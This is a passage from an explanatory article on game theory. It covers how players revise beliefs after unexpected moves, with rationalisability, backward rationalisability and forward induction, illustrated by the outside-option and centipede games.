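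Ghani also allows for errors in the payoffs. A move is approximately acceptable if the player would accept it after some change of at most e in each payoff. For a maximiser, such a move gives at most 2e less than the best one, since its own payoff might rise by e while the best payoff falls by e. In simultaneous games with finitely many moves, allowing for errors in the whole game gives the same result as allowing for them in each player's choice separately. Ghani proves only one half of this equality for games played in sequence. Games that mix simultaneous and sequential moves need a more general framework called open games, which Bolt extends to players who hold probabilistic beliefs and update them.

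Bolt and colleagues cover only games with a fixed number of rounds. Escardó and Oliva's original product, which returns a single play, also works for some games without one. Suppose Ann names a whole number, the players then make that many further moves, and the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every play ends, but there is no limit on how long one can last, so there is no last round to work back from. The product still finds an optimal strategy because every play is decided after finitely many moves, provided that each player has a selection function that always returns a move.

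Escardó and Oliva's later work also lets the available moves depend on earlier ones, as in noughts and crosses, where the first player chooses from nine squares and the second from eight. They wrote their definitions and proofs in Agda, a programming language that checks proofs, so the same code can be used to check the theorem and compute optimal strategies. With best play, noughts and crosses is a draw, and so is the version in which the players try to avoid making three in a row.

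*Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) observes that optimal selection requires perfect knowledge of the available choices and the ability to always pick the best one. It proposes a programming language in which programmers can supply their own selection strategies instead.

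## What players believe after an unexpected move

Backward induction gives Bob's best reply to each of Ann's moves regardless of why she made it, but Bob might well wonder why. If Ann makes a move he was sure she would not make, his conjecture about her was wrong, and he needs a new one before he can decide how to respond.

A payoff table does not show the point at which a player sees an unexpected move, so rationalisability, when applied to the table of a sequential game, requires only that a strategy be a best response to a conjecture held before play begins. The empty threat in the entry game survives because the monopolist may be certain that its rival will stay out, even though entry would refute that conjecture.

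In some games, the payoff table excludes no plans. *Sequential Games*, part of a textbook by Pierpaolo Battigalli, Emiliano Catonini and Nicodemo De Vito, describes two players who take turns deciding whether to take a sum of money. The sum starts at 1 dollar and grows to 4 dollars by the fourth and last turn. If the last player leaves the 4 dollars, the other player gets them. Even a plan to leave them is rationalisable in the payoff table, because the last player may be certain that the other will take the first dollar and end the game.

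### A game with an outside option

In a standard example, Ann first chooses Out or In. Out ends the game and gives her and Bob 2 each. After In, they simultaneously choose B or S. Both want to match, but Ann prefers matching on B and Bob prefers matching on S.

| | Bob: B | Bob: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: In, then B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: In, then S** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

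A game tree can show the simultaneous choice as if Ann moved first and Bob moved second without seeing her choice. Bob then has a single information set, a point at which he knows only that one of two histories has occurred: In followed by B, or In followed by S.

Going In and then playing S gives Ann at most 1, so Out strictly dominates it. If she thinks Bob will play B with probability q, going In and then playing B gives her an expected payoff of 3q, which beats Out when q is above 2/3. If Bob is certain that Ann will choose Out, both of his strategies are best responses, since he gets 2 either way. But if Ann then goes In, he has to revise that belief.

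### Keeping a conjecture until it fails

Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, describes a player's changing beliefs with a consistent updating system. It assigns a conjecture c(h) to each of the player's information sets h, subject to two conditions:

1. c(h) gives positive probability to strategies of the others that allow play to reach h;
2. if g comes before h and c(g) already gave such strategies positive probability, then c(h) = c(g).

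Players keep a conjecture until the observed moves refute it. Strategies that those moves have ruled out can stay in the conjecture, but they no longer affect the player's choice. This has the same effect as updating by Bayes' rule, which removes those strategies and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

| Bob's probabilities | Out | In, then B | In, then S |
|---|---|---|---|
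| **Before Ann moves** | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **After In** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In this example, Bob thought In was unlikely but possible. After In, B is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to him and S is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so he plays B. If he had been certain of Out, applying the rule would have meant dividing by zero. He would have needed a new conjecture, and under the two conditions he could have split his probability between Ann's B and S in any way.

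A strategy is a sequential best response to an updating system if, at every information set the strategy does not rule out, no other continuation is better for the player given her conjecture at that point. If Ann chooses Out, for example, her plan for what to do after In does not have to be optimal.

Without the second condition, players could change their minds for no reason and end up doing something foolish. *Sequential Games* has an example in which Ann, Bob and Carol always receive the same payoff. Ann can choose Out, which gives everyone 2, or In. If she chooses In, Bob chooses left, right or middle, and middle ends the game with a payoff of 1. After left or right, Ann can either stop, which gives everyone 1, or let Carol choose between 3 and 0.

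Suppose Ann goes In because she is certain that Bob will go left and Carol will then choose 3. If Bob does go left, Ann has no reason to doubt Carol, and stopping would give her 1 when Out would have given her 2. If Bob goes right, he refutes her conjecture, and her new one may include doubts about Carol that justify stopping. A strategy that goes In and stops after only one of Bob's moves can therefore be a sequential best response, but Out strictly dominates one that goes In and stops after both.

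The example also shows why conjectures have to be about whole strategies. If Bob considered Ann's possible moves one at a time, he might expect her to stop whichever side he chose, and so choose middle, which gives him 1. But if he believes that she is rational, he must expect her to let Carol choose on at least one side. One of the two sides then has a probability of at least one half of leading to Carol, who will choose 3. That side is worth at least 1.5 to Bob, so he never chooses middle.

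### Three ways to interpret a surprise

An updating system specifies when a player needs a new conjecture but not what it should be. In the lecture slides *Rationalizability in Multistage games*, Battigalli (2025) asks whether Bob, who was certain that Ann would choose Out, should still believe she is rational when she goes In. Game theorists have given three main answers.

One approach requires players to believe in each other's rationality only at the start of the game. Bob begins by believing that Ann is rational, but if she then makes a move he did not expect, he may believe anything consistent with the moves he has seen, including that she is about to play S.

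Another view is that Bob should expect rational play from now on, whatever has happened so far. He may think that Ann went In by mistake, but he still expects her to choose sensibly between B and S.

On the most demanding view, Bob should believe that Ann is rational for as long as the evidence allows. Going In makes sense for her only if she then plays B, so he should expect her to play B.

### Believing in rationality at the start

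Initial rationalisability is a procedure that requires belief in rationality only at the start of the game. The first round keeps only strategies that are sequential best responses to some updating system. Each later round keeps only those that are sequential best responses under some initial conjecture that gives weight only to the remaining strategies. The procedure does not restrict the conjectures players adopt after an unexpected move in this way.

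An equivalent test uses dominance. A strategy is conditionally dominated if, once play has reached some information set that the strategy allows, another strategy (possibly mixed) does better whatever the others do. *Sequential Games* shows that the first round removes exactly the conditionally dominated strategies and later rounds remove strictly dominated strategies from the remaining table.

In the entry game, the procedure removes the incumbent's option to fight and then the entrant's option to stay out, so initial belief in rationality is enough to rule out the incumbent's empty threat.

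The procedure eliminates much less in the outside-option game. The first round removes Ann's plan to go In and play S, and later rounds remove nothing. Bob can still justify S if he is certain at the start that Ann will choose Out and, should she go In, concludes that she is irrational and will play S. Ann can justify Out by expecting Bob to play S. The surviving strategies are the same as those left in the table.

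Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, characterised the possible outcomes of perfect-information games in which no player gets the same payoff at two different end points. If the players are rational and have common belief in rationality at the start, the possible outcomes are those that remain after removing weakly dominated strategies once and then repeatedly removing strictly dominated ones.

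The first round uses weak dominance because a rational player must choose well even at points she did not expect to reach. In these games, the strategies that meet this requirement are essentially those that no other strategy weakly dominates. Later rounds use strict dominance because they depend only on players' initial conjectures, which can assign zero probability to some of the others' remaining strategies.

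### Four chances to stop

Ben-Porath illustrates the result with a short version of the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue.

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at once** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob stops at his first move** | −1 | 2 |
| **Ann stops at her second move** | 3 | 1 |
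| **Bob stops at his second move** | 2 | 4 |
| **Nobody stops** | 5 | 3 |

By backward induction, Bob would stop at the last move, so Ann would stop just before it, Bob would stop at his first move, and Ann therefore stops at once. The elimination procedure excludes less. The weak round removes only Bob's plan to continue twice. Ann's plan to continue twice is then strictly dominated. It gives her −1 if Bob stops at his first move and 2 if he stops at his second, while stopping at once with probability 1/4 and at her second move with probability 3/4 gives her −0.75 and 2.25. No other plan is strictly dominated, so the game can end at any of the first three moves.

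If Ann continues at her first move, Bob has to explain it somehow. Ben-Porath considers three theories he might adopt.

- Ann is irrational and equally likely to stop or continue at her next move. Continuing is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 to Bob, compared with 2 from stopping.
- Ann is rational but thinks that Bob is equally likely to stop or continue at the last move. She would then continue again, because this is worth 3.5 to her rather than 3, so Bob should continue and collect 4 at the end.
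- Ann is rational and believes that Bob is too, but she expects him to conclude from her move that she is irrational and might continue again. She is planning to stop at her next move, so Bob should stop now.

Only the last theory leads Bob to make the backward induction move. In each theory, someone ends up doubting someone's rationality, and Ben-Porath sees no clear reason to prefer one theory to the others.

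Ann can therefore continue even if everyone is certain of everyone's rationality at the start. Suppose she thinks Bob will stop with probability 0.7 and continue with probability 0.3. Continuing is then worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.2 to her, which is better than 0. The Bob who stops is certain that she will continue once and then stop. The Bob who continues was certain that she would stop at once, and when she does not, he decides that she is irrational and might do anything. Both types of Bob are rational, and both were certain at the start that Ann was rational.

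### Doubts about payoffs

Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, had already used a different argument to arrive at one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. In their account, players take an unexpected move as evidence that the player who made it has different payoffs from those they had assumed.

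In one model, each player has a small probability of being indifferent between all outcomes, and therefore willing to do anything. If weakly dominated strategies are removed round after round, and the probability then shrinks towards zero, the strategies that can survive are exactly those left in the original game after one round of removing weakly dominated strategies and then repeated rounds of removing strictly dominated ones. Players know their own payoffs and so avoid weakly dominated strategies, but they can't be quite sure that the others do the same. A small enough doubt cannot outweigh a strict advantage, which holds in every case, but it can outweigh a weak one, which may depend entirely on cases that had seemed impossible.

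This also avoids the conflicting assumptions behind repeated weak elimination. *The equivalence of the Dekel-Fudenberg iterative procedure and weakly perfect rationalizability* (2000) derives the same procedure from small perturbations of the players' strategies instead of their payoffs.

Dekel and Fudenberg point out that the procedure allows some cooperation when two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times, whereas repeated weak elimination leaves only constant defection. With the earlier payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. If there are three repetitions, the round of weak elimination removes strategies that would cooperate in the third. But Ann may expect Bob to defect in the first repetition, to cooperate in the second only if she cooperated in the first, and to defect in the third. She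 then gets 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 by cooperating in the first repetition and defecting in the other two, compared with 3 by always defecting.

Bob's strategy survives because he may be certain that Ann will always defect, in which case he expects to do the same. If she surprises him by cooperating, he may decide that she would cooperate in the third repetition if he cooperated in the second. Cooperating lowers his payoff by 1 in the second repetition, but defecting against a cooperator in the third would raise it by 3.

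### Where rational players never go

Reny (1995) argues in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* that players cannot hold beliefs about rationality throughout the centipede game. Backward induction in this game seems to need only rationality and those beliefs.

Suppose that Ann has continued and that rationality is still common belief when Bob makes his first move. Bob would stop at the last move, so Ann would stop at the move before, so Bob will stop now. Ann believes this, and she has learned nothing since her own move, so she already believed it when she moved. But then she chose −1 over 0, which is not rational. Rationality therefore cannot still be common belief after her move. Reny concludes that a player can rationally depart from the subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if rationality is common belief at the start.

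Ken Binmore had made a similar objection in 1987. He later thought, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, that most of the field had accepted his claim that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after someone had deviated from it.

The objection also applies to theories in which players believe in each other's rationality for as long as they can. Battigalli illustrates this with a game in which Ann might gain by pretending to be irrational. She can end the game by choosing A. If she chooses L or R instead, Bob responds without seeing which one she chose. The following payoffs fit his description.

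| | Bob: l | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: L** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Ann: R** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

A strictly dominates R, so if Bob has to move and still thinks Ann is rational, he concludes that she chose L and plays l. Ann foresees this and chooses A. But if Bob does have to move, Ann has not reasoned this way, so it is unclear why he should still think she is rational. Perhaps she chose L hoping he would think she might have chosen R and respond with r, which gives her 2.

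Battigalli replies that the theory is consistent if it assumes common belief in rationality only at the start of the game. After that, the theory restricts how players revise their beliefs. They share a list of hypotheses about each other, each stronger than the one before, and always hold the strongest one that fits the moves so far. When Bob has to move, he drops the hypothesis that Ann has followed the whole argument, but he can keep the weaker one that she avoids strictly dominated strategies. Ann knows this, so she has nothing to gain by pretending.

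This answers the charge of contradiction, but it makes feigned irrationality useless by assuming that Bob will never be fooled. Battigalli concedes that theories of this kind ignore the problem of manipulation or at best neutralise it. If players believe in rationality only at the start of the game, feigned irrationality can work. Bob may be certain that Ann will play A and, when she doesn't, suspect that she has played R and respond with r. Ann can then justify playing L if she thinks the probability that Bob will play r is at least one half.

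Other theorists defend backward induction. Asheim (1999) notes that Ben-Porath and Robert Aumann reached opposite conclusions about it. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) proves that Ann stops at once if it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at every point play actually reaches.

The difference between knowledge and certainty doesn't affect which strategies are possible in simultaneous games, but it matters a great deal in sequential ones. In the centipede game, Ann's reason for continuing was that Bob might be wrongly certain that she would stop at once. People can only know what is true, so if Ann is going to continue, Bob cannot have known that she would stop. Her move therefore doesn't contradict anything he knew, and he still knows that she will choose rationally at her next turn. Aumann's assumption rules out the kind of surprise that Ben-Porath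 studies. It suits players who can't be wrong about each other, but being rational doesn't guarantee that.

### Does the updating rule matter?

Battigalli's two conditions allow a player's new conjecture about an opponent to depend on her own move, even when that move doesn't affect what she learns about him. Suppose that Ann chooses left or right while Bob decides whether to quit or go on, and she is certain that he will quit. If he goes on, she learns the same thing about him whether she went left or right, but the conditions allow her to form a different conjecture in each case.

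*Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) compares three rules for how players revise their conjectures. The loosest requires only that players update a conjecture whenever they can. A stricter rule also requires that the same information about the others lead to the same conjecture. The strictest requires a player's conjectures to fit together as if the player had worked out in advance what to believe given any possible fact about the others' strategies.

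All three rules lead to the same rationalisable strategies under each of the three ways to interpret a surprise. A strategy that goes right never reaches the point after left, so what Ann would have believed there doesn't affect whether the strategy is a sequential best response. Ann also doesn't need to know beforehand how she would react if Bob went on. But the choice of rule can matter if the theory also assumes something specific about the players' beliefs in a particular setting.

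### Beliefs that nobody can observe

The three interpretations of a surprise lead to different predictions, but an experimenter may be unable to find out which one a player uses. In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) uses the outside-option game to explain why. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann chooses Out because both players would choose S after In. To check that Bob would expect S, an experimenter could offer him a bet on Ann's choice once she had gone In, but she never goes In. If asked at the start how likely she is to go In and play S, Bob would say zero, and he cannot update from zero to a belief about what she would play after In.

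Ann's belief that Bob would play S is just as hard to test. She can bet on it before the game, but because she then chooses Out, the bet is never settled, so she has no incentive to bet honestly.

Siniscalchi proposes a slightly stronger standard, structural rationality, under which players treat every surprise as possible, however unlikely. A strategy is structurally rational if it is a best response to every conjecture in a sequence that converges to the player's actual beliefs, where each conjecture gives all of the player's information sets some chance of being reached. Suppose Ann can stop and get 2, or continue. She is certain that if she continues, Bob will end the game, which also gives her 2. If he didn't, she could get 4. Both of her moves are sequential best responses, but only continuing is structurally rational. Siniscalchi proves that structurally rational strategies are always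 sequential best responses, and that the two standards differ only for special combinations of payoffs.

Under this standard, an experiment can reveal beliefs about moves that nobody makes. Each player reports a complete strategy and bets on the others' strategies. The experimenter then picks one player at random, who plays the game while the experimenter carries out the strategies that the others reported. The reports settle the bets, and the chosen player may also earn a small bonus for playing as reported. If Bob is certain of Out and gives no thought to surprises, he loses nothing by misreporting what he would do after In, but if he allows for even a tiny chance of In, he does better by reporting truthfully.

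## Expecting rational play from now on

If Ann goes In when Bob was sure she would choose Out, he can treat her move as a slip and infer nothing from it about what she will do next. He then predicts the rest of the game by assuming that everyone will play rationally from that point on.

In 1975 Selten used the idea of slips, or a "trembling hand", to refine equilibrium. Antonio Penta and Andrés Perea independently built that idea into forms of rationalisability that do not assume equilibrium. Penta's is called backward rationalisability, and Perea's *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) calls his assumption common belief in future rationality. At every point in the game, each player believes that the others will choose rationally now and later, believes that they always believe the same about everyone else, and so on. Players need not believe anything in particular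 about moves already made.

### The elimination procedure

Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, give a procedure for games in which players see all earlier moves but may sometimes move at the same time. It begins with every strategy. A strategy s survives round k if its player could have an updating system, with a conjecture c(h) at each point h, such that

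1. from every point h onwards, s is a best response to c(h), even if s itself would never lead to h;
2. whenever c(h) gives positive probability to a strategy t, some strategy that survived round k − 1 makes the same choices as t at h and at every later point.

The second condition does not restrict what t does before h, so Bob may expect Ann to continue with a surviving strategy that would never have led to h. The first condition is strict about unreached points because Bob's predictions after a surprise depend on what Ann planned to do at those points.

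In the outside-option game, let q be the probability that Ann gives to Bob playing B.

| Ann's strategy | Best response when |
|---|---|
| **Out, planning S after In** | q is at most 1/4 |
| **Out, planning B after In** | q is between 1/4 and 2/3 |
| **In, then B** | q is at least 2/3 |
| **In, then S** | never |

The first round removes only Ann's plan to go In and play S. Both of Bob's strategies survive, since each is a best response to some conjecture about what Ann does after In.

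In the second round, Bob can still expect Ann to play S after In, because her plan to stay Out and play S survived. In that case, he supposes that she meant to stay out, went in by mistake and will now follow the rest of her plan. He can also expect her to play B. No further strategies are eliminated, so Ann can still choose Out, or In followed by B, and Bob can still choose either reply.

Bob can expect S after In only if he was initially certain that Ann would choose Out. If he initially gave any probability to Ann going In and playing B, he must update that conjecture after seeing In, which leaves him certain of B.

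Belief in rationality at the start of the game leaves the same strategies in this example, but under that assumption Bob justified S by deciding that Ann was irrational. If he expects rational play from now on, he instead thinks she made one mistake and is now choosing sensibly, since S is her best choice if she expects him to play S.

### Back to the centipede

In Ben-Porath's centipede game, initial belief in rationality allows the game to end at any of the first three moves, but backward rationalisability allows only one ending.

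| Round | Plans removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Bob continues at his second move | Stopping gives him 4 rather than 3 |
| **2** | Ann continues at her second move | She expects Bob to stop next, so she gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing |
| **3** | Bob continues at his first move | He expects Ann to stop next, so he gets 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing |
| **4** | Ann continues at her first move | She expects Bob to stop next, so she gets 0 by stopping and −1 by continuing |

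Bob may have been certain that Ann would stop at once. If she continues instead, he must still expect her to stop at her next turn, so he can't conclude that she is moving at random or hoping that he will continue at the end.

The same argument works in every game with perfect information and no relevant ties. If at most k moves remain, k rounds are enough to determine what everyone will do from there. Battigalli and De Vito use this argument to prove that the players' plans and their beliefs about each other both follow backward induction.

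### Solving each part separately

Catonini and Penta prove that backward rationalisability makes the same prediction for the rest of a game as it would for a new game starting at that point. After In, Ann and Bob face a matching game in which both B and S are rationalisable. So backward rationalisability allows both after In, even though Ann gave up a guaranteed payoff of 2 to get there.

One can therefore apply ordinary rationalisability to the last choices and work backwards, keeping at each step only strategies whose later choices have survived. The result may include some extra strategies, but these differ from the backward rationalisable ones only at points in the game that the strategies themselves prevent play from reaching.

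Perea's backward dominance algorithm keeps a separate list of strategies for each point in the game. If a strategy is strictly dominated at some point, the algorithm removes it from the lists for that point and all earlier points, but not later ones. At the start of the outside-option game, Out strictly dominates going In and playing S, so the algorithm removes that strategy from the first list. It stays on the list for the point after In because Out is no longer available there, so Bob can still expect S.

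Perea uses three versions of one game to show that this way of treating the past has an odd consequence. The payoffs are below.

| | Bob: l | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: a** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: b** | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Ann: c** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If they choose simultaneously, Bob must believe that Ann is choosing rationally now. He rules out c, which b strictly dominates, and plays l. Ann expects this and plays a. But if Ann moves first and Bob moves second without seeing her choice, her choice is already in the past when he moves. He may then believe that she played c by mistake and respond with r, so Ann can expect r and play b. The prediction changes even though neither player has learned anything new. Anyone who applies the concept must therefore decide whether the order of hidden moves matters or is just a convenient way to draw the tree.

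Surprises need not reveal anything about private information either. In an example from Catonini and Penta, Ann and Bob each own an item worth 1 or 2 and know only the value of their own. Ann chooses between barter and joint production. Under barter, each can offer to swap, at a cost of, say, 0.1, and they swap only if both offer. Under production, each receives three quarters of the combined value, minus a cost of, say, 0.4.

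Nobody with an item worth 2 offers to swap, since the best they could get is 1.9. Only owners of an item worth 1 might offer, so nobody can gain by swapping with them, and nobody offers. If Ann's item is worth 1, she chooses production, which gives her at least 1.1. If her item is worth 2, she chooses barter only if she thinks there is at least an 80% chance that Bob's is worth 1. Barter therefore makes sense for Ann only if her item is worth 2. But if Bob did not expect barter, he may still believe that her item is worth 1 and that she chose barter by mistake.

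### Ties and repeated moves

When a game has perfect information and each player moves in only one round, the strategies that meet Bolt and colleagues' standard of a plausible hypothesis about later players are exactly the backward rationalisable ones, even if there are ties. The two standards can differ when someone moves more than once. In the investment game, Ann could keep 2 or hire Bob, who might leave her with 3 or 0. Suppose she can also cancel after hiring him but before he picks a fund, which leaves her with 1.

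If we treat Ann at her second move as a separate player, hiring Bob and then cancelling is acceptable. The first Ann hires him because she expects the second Ann not to cancel and Bob to pick the high fund. The second Ann cancels because she expects him to pick the low fund. Yet Ann ends up with 1 when she could have kept 2.

Backward rationalisability excludes this strategy. Hiring Bob is a best response only if Ann gives the high fund a probability of at least 2/3, while cancelling is a best response only if she gives it at most 1/3. Nothing happens between her two moves to refute her conjecture, so she must use the same one for both. If another player surprised her in between, she could form a new conjecture and might have a good reason to cancel.

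Bonanno deliberately omits this link between a player's moves. His models contain no strategies. Each state specifies one complete play and each player's beliefs, when it is her turn, about what will follow each available move. It does not specify what she believed earlier or what anyone would have done elsewhere in the tree.

Players have forward belief in rationality if everyone who moves is rational, believes that later movers will be rational, believes that those movers will believe the same of the ones after them, and so on. Bonanno proves that exactly the plays left by his backward deletion of choices can then occur.

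This avoids difficult questions about what players would have believed at points they never reached, but it also allows more strategies. In the outside-option game, Ann can go In because she hopes to match on B, then choose S because she now expects Bob to play S. Each choice is reasonable given what she believes at the time, even though nothing has happened to change her mind. Backward rationalisability removes that strategy in the first round.

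### Plans and slips

Reny argued that rationality cannot remain common belief after Ann continues in the centipede game. Backward rationalisability seems to need a very similar belief at that point, because Bob must still expect her to play rationally from then on.

Battigalli and De Vito resolve this by separating what players plan from what they do. In most models, a strategy represents both, so nobody can fail to carry out a plan. In their model, Ann's plan consists of her beliefs about her own future moves, and her actual moves may differ from it. She is rational if she plans optimally, given what she expects of the others, and then does what she planned.

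Suppose that at every point in the game, Bob believes that Ann has planned optimally and will follow her plan from now on, even if she has not followed it so far. If all players hold such beliefs about each other, everyone always believes that they do, and so on, then players who carry out their plans use backward rationalisable strategies. In a model that includes every possible set of beliefs, all the backward rationalisable strategies can occur.

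This avoids Reny's contradiction. When Ann continues in the centipede game, Bob can no longer believe that she has done everything she planned. But he never sees her plan, so he can still believe that it was a good one.

Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper proposed another solution in *Keep "Hoping" for Rationality* (2009). They use what Battigalli and De Vito describe as a future-oriented concept of rationality, in which a player's rationality at any stage depends only on the choices she still has to make. A player who has just made a bad move can therefore count as rational again. A belief is stable if players keep it whatever they learn during the game. Bob can see Ann make an irrational move and still consistently believe that she is rational from then on. Baltag and his colleagues show that rationality and common knowledge of stable belief in rationality lead to the backward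 induction outcome.

### Is every surprise a mistake?

Catonini and Penta stress that backward rationalisability allows players to treat a surprise as a mistake but does not generally require them to. This distinction matters in a simplified version of one of their examples. Ann can stop, which gives her 3 and Bob 5, or continue, after which they choose simultaneously.

| | Bob: w | Bob: m | Bob: e |
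|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: n** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Ann: c** | 1, 2 | 8, 0 | 8, 1 |
| **Ann: s** | 0, 0 | 9, 2 | 9, 3 |

Suppose Bob was certain that Ann would stop, but she continues. If she continued deliberately, she won't play n, because n gives her only 2 and she could have had 3 by stopping. If she continued by mistake, she won't play s. Planning s makes sense only if she thinks Bob is at least 50% likely to play m or e, but then s is worth at least 4.5 to her, so she would not have planned to stop.

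Playing m is a best response for Bob only if he thinks both n and s are possible. If he gives each a probability of one half, m is worth 2 to him, while w and e are worth 1.5. He therefore plays m only if he is unsure whether Ann continued by mistake. Backward rationalisability keeps m, but would rule it out if Bob had to treat every surprise as a mistake, or every surprise as deliberate.

### Ignoring the evidence

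The main objection to backward rationalisability is that people learn about each other from what they do. Battigalli and De Vito acknowledge that a player who reasons by backward rationalisability may "stubbornly neglect the past". In the outside-option game, going In makes sense for Ann only if she then plays B. Her move therefore looks like good evidence that she will play B, and Bob ignores that evidence if he plays S.

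One reply is that such evidence is ambiguous. Ann may have gone In because she hoped to match on B, or she may have meant to stay out and gone In by mistake. Which is more likely depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose that before the game Bob thought there was a 1% chance that Ann planned to go In and play B. Otherwise, he thought, she planned to stay out, with a 1% chance of going In by mistake, and to play S if she found herself in. After In, the two explanations are about equally likely, so S is worth about 1.5 to him and B about 0.5, and he should play S. If the chance of a mistake were only 0.1%, the probability that she will play B would be about 0.91, and he should play B.

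This is a good reply when there has been only one surprise and mistakes are fairly common. It becomes much weaker as surprises accumulate. If each move has an independent 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance that Ann makes five mistakes in a row is one in ten billion. After five unexpected moves, almost any other explanation would be more likely, including that Bob has misunderstood her payoffs or the way she thinks.

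Ambiguity also does little to justify backward induction in the centipede game, because if Bob cannot tell why Ann continued, he might reasonably continue too. It is a better reason to let Bob believe anything consistent with the moves he has seen, as he may when players believe in rationality only at the start of the game.

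## Reading past moves as rational

When Ann makes a move Bob didn't expect, he can also assume that she chose it deliberately and ask what plan would make it sensible. In the outside-option game, Ann can take 2 or go In and play a matching game with Bob. Playing S after In gives her at most 1, which is less than the 2 she gave up. So if she went In on purpose, she plans to play B.

Interpreting past moves as rational is called forward induction. In *Strategic Rationality Orderings*, Battigalli (1996) calls the idea behind it the rationalisation principle, which says that a player should try to interpret what she knows about her opponents' behaviour on the assumption that they are rational. The stronger best-rationalisation principle requires players to credit the others with the highest degree of strategic sophistication that fits the moves so far. Pearce had already built this idea into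 a procedure called extensive-form rationalisability in 1984 ("extensive form" means a game tree).

### Two forms of one procedure

Pearce's procedure eliminates strategies in rounds. In Battigalli's slightly simplified statement, a strategy s survives a round if it survived the one before and its player could have an updating system, with a conjecture c(h) at each information set h, that meets two conditions wherever both s and the others' surviving strategies can lead:

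1. c(h) gives weight only to the others' surviving strategies;
2. from h onwards, s does at least as well against c(h) as every surviving strategy of the same player.

These conditions do not explain what a player should think at a point that the surviving strategies no longer reach. Battigalli's own version does. Let R(0) contain all strategies and R(n) those that survive n rounds. A strategy s belongs to R(n) if its player could have an updating system such that

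1. at every h, and for every k below n, c(h) gives weight only to the others' strategies in R(k), provided that some of those strategies can lead to h;
2. wherever s can lead, it is a best response to c(h) among all the player's strategies.

The sets R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on are the shared list of hypotheses that Battigalli used to answer the charge of contradiction. A player always believes the strongest hypothesis consistent with the observed moves.

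Battigalli proves that the two versions leave the same strategies after every round. Pearce compares s only with other survivors, but this doesn't change the result, because the best responses to a conjecture about survivors always include a survivor. At points that the survivors no longer reach, the conjecture that supported s in an earlier round can still justify it.

### Three rounds on the outside-option game

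| Round | Strategy removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Ann goes In and plays S | She gets at most 1, and Out gives her 2 |
| **2** | Bob plays S | After In, Ann's only remaining strategy plays B, so B gives him 1 and S gives him 0 |
| **3** | Ann chooses Out | She expects B, so going In and playing B gives her 3 rather than 2 |

The only remaining profile has Ann going In and playing B, and Bob playing B. Belief in rationality at the start of the game and backward rationalisability both eliminate nothing after the first round, because they let Bob attribute Ann's choice of In to irrationality or a mistake. Here he cannot, because her choice has a rational explanation.

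Ann gets her favourite outcome because she could have left, although she never does. If they played the matching game without the option to leave, both B and S would be rationalisable. Bob would have been better off if Ann had left, because each would then have received 2.

The prediction holds even if Bob moderately doubts that Ann will play B, since B is his best response after In as long as he assigns a probability of at least 3/4 to her playing B.

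### Bernheim's argument of 1984

Bernheim had reasoned in the same way about a game he took from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Player A chooses l, m or r, and l ends the game. After m or r, player B chooses L or R without knowing which of the two A picked. Here l corresponds to Out, m to In followed by B, and r to In followed by S, while L and R correspond to Bob's B and S.

The game has two equilibria, (l, R) and (m, L), and both pass the usual tests for sequential games. Subgame rationalisability excludes only r. Bernheim pointed out that if B has to move, A must have chosen m, since no conjecture justifies r. A would choose m only if she thought B was very likely to play L. B should therefore play L. A can work this out, so she should choose m.

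The usual argument against (l, R) reached the same conclusion by deleting r and then deleting R as weakly dominated. Bernheim distrusted it because the result of such deletions can depend on their order. In his own argument, B drops R because of what he infers about A's beliefs from her move. B can make such an inference only if players are free to hold different beliefs. In the equilibrium (l, R), everyone agrees that B would play R, so B has nothing to learn about what A expects. Bernheim therefore thought that the argument could not be made within an equilibrium approach. Adding psychological "types" that incline players to particular strategies would rescue the approach only if the type inclined to r had a probability of exactly zero, and he saw no basis for that in equilibrium theory.

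### Strong belief

A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start of the game and remains certain at every information set that is consistent with it. Siniscalchi and Battigalli (1999), in *An Epistemic Characterisation of Extensive Form Rationalisability*, proved that a strategy profile is extensive-form rationalisable exactly when players could choose it while

- (0) everyone is rational;
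- (1) everyone strongly believes (0);
- (2) everyone strongly believes (0) and (1) together;
- (3) everyone strongly believes (0), (1) and (2) together, and so on.

Game theorists call this "rationality and common strong belief in rationality". In the outside-option game, Ann does not go In to play S, by (0). Bob answers In with B, by (1), and Ann can count on Bob to play B, by (2).

The result requires a model that contains every belief the players could hold. To decide whether a rational Ann could have gone In, Bob has to consider every belief she might have had. If the model left out the belief that he will play B, he would find no rational explanation for her move and could believe anything. According to Perea's *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, backward rationalisability needs no such model, because each player can assume throughout that the others reason as she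 does. A forward reasoner sometimes has to give up that assumption to make sense of a move.

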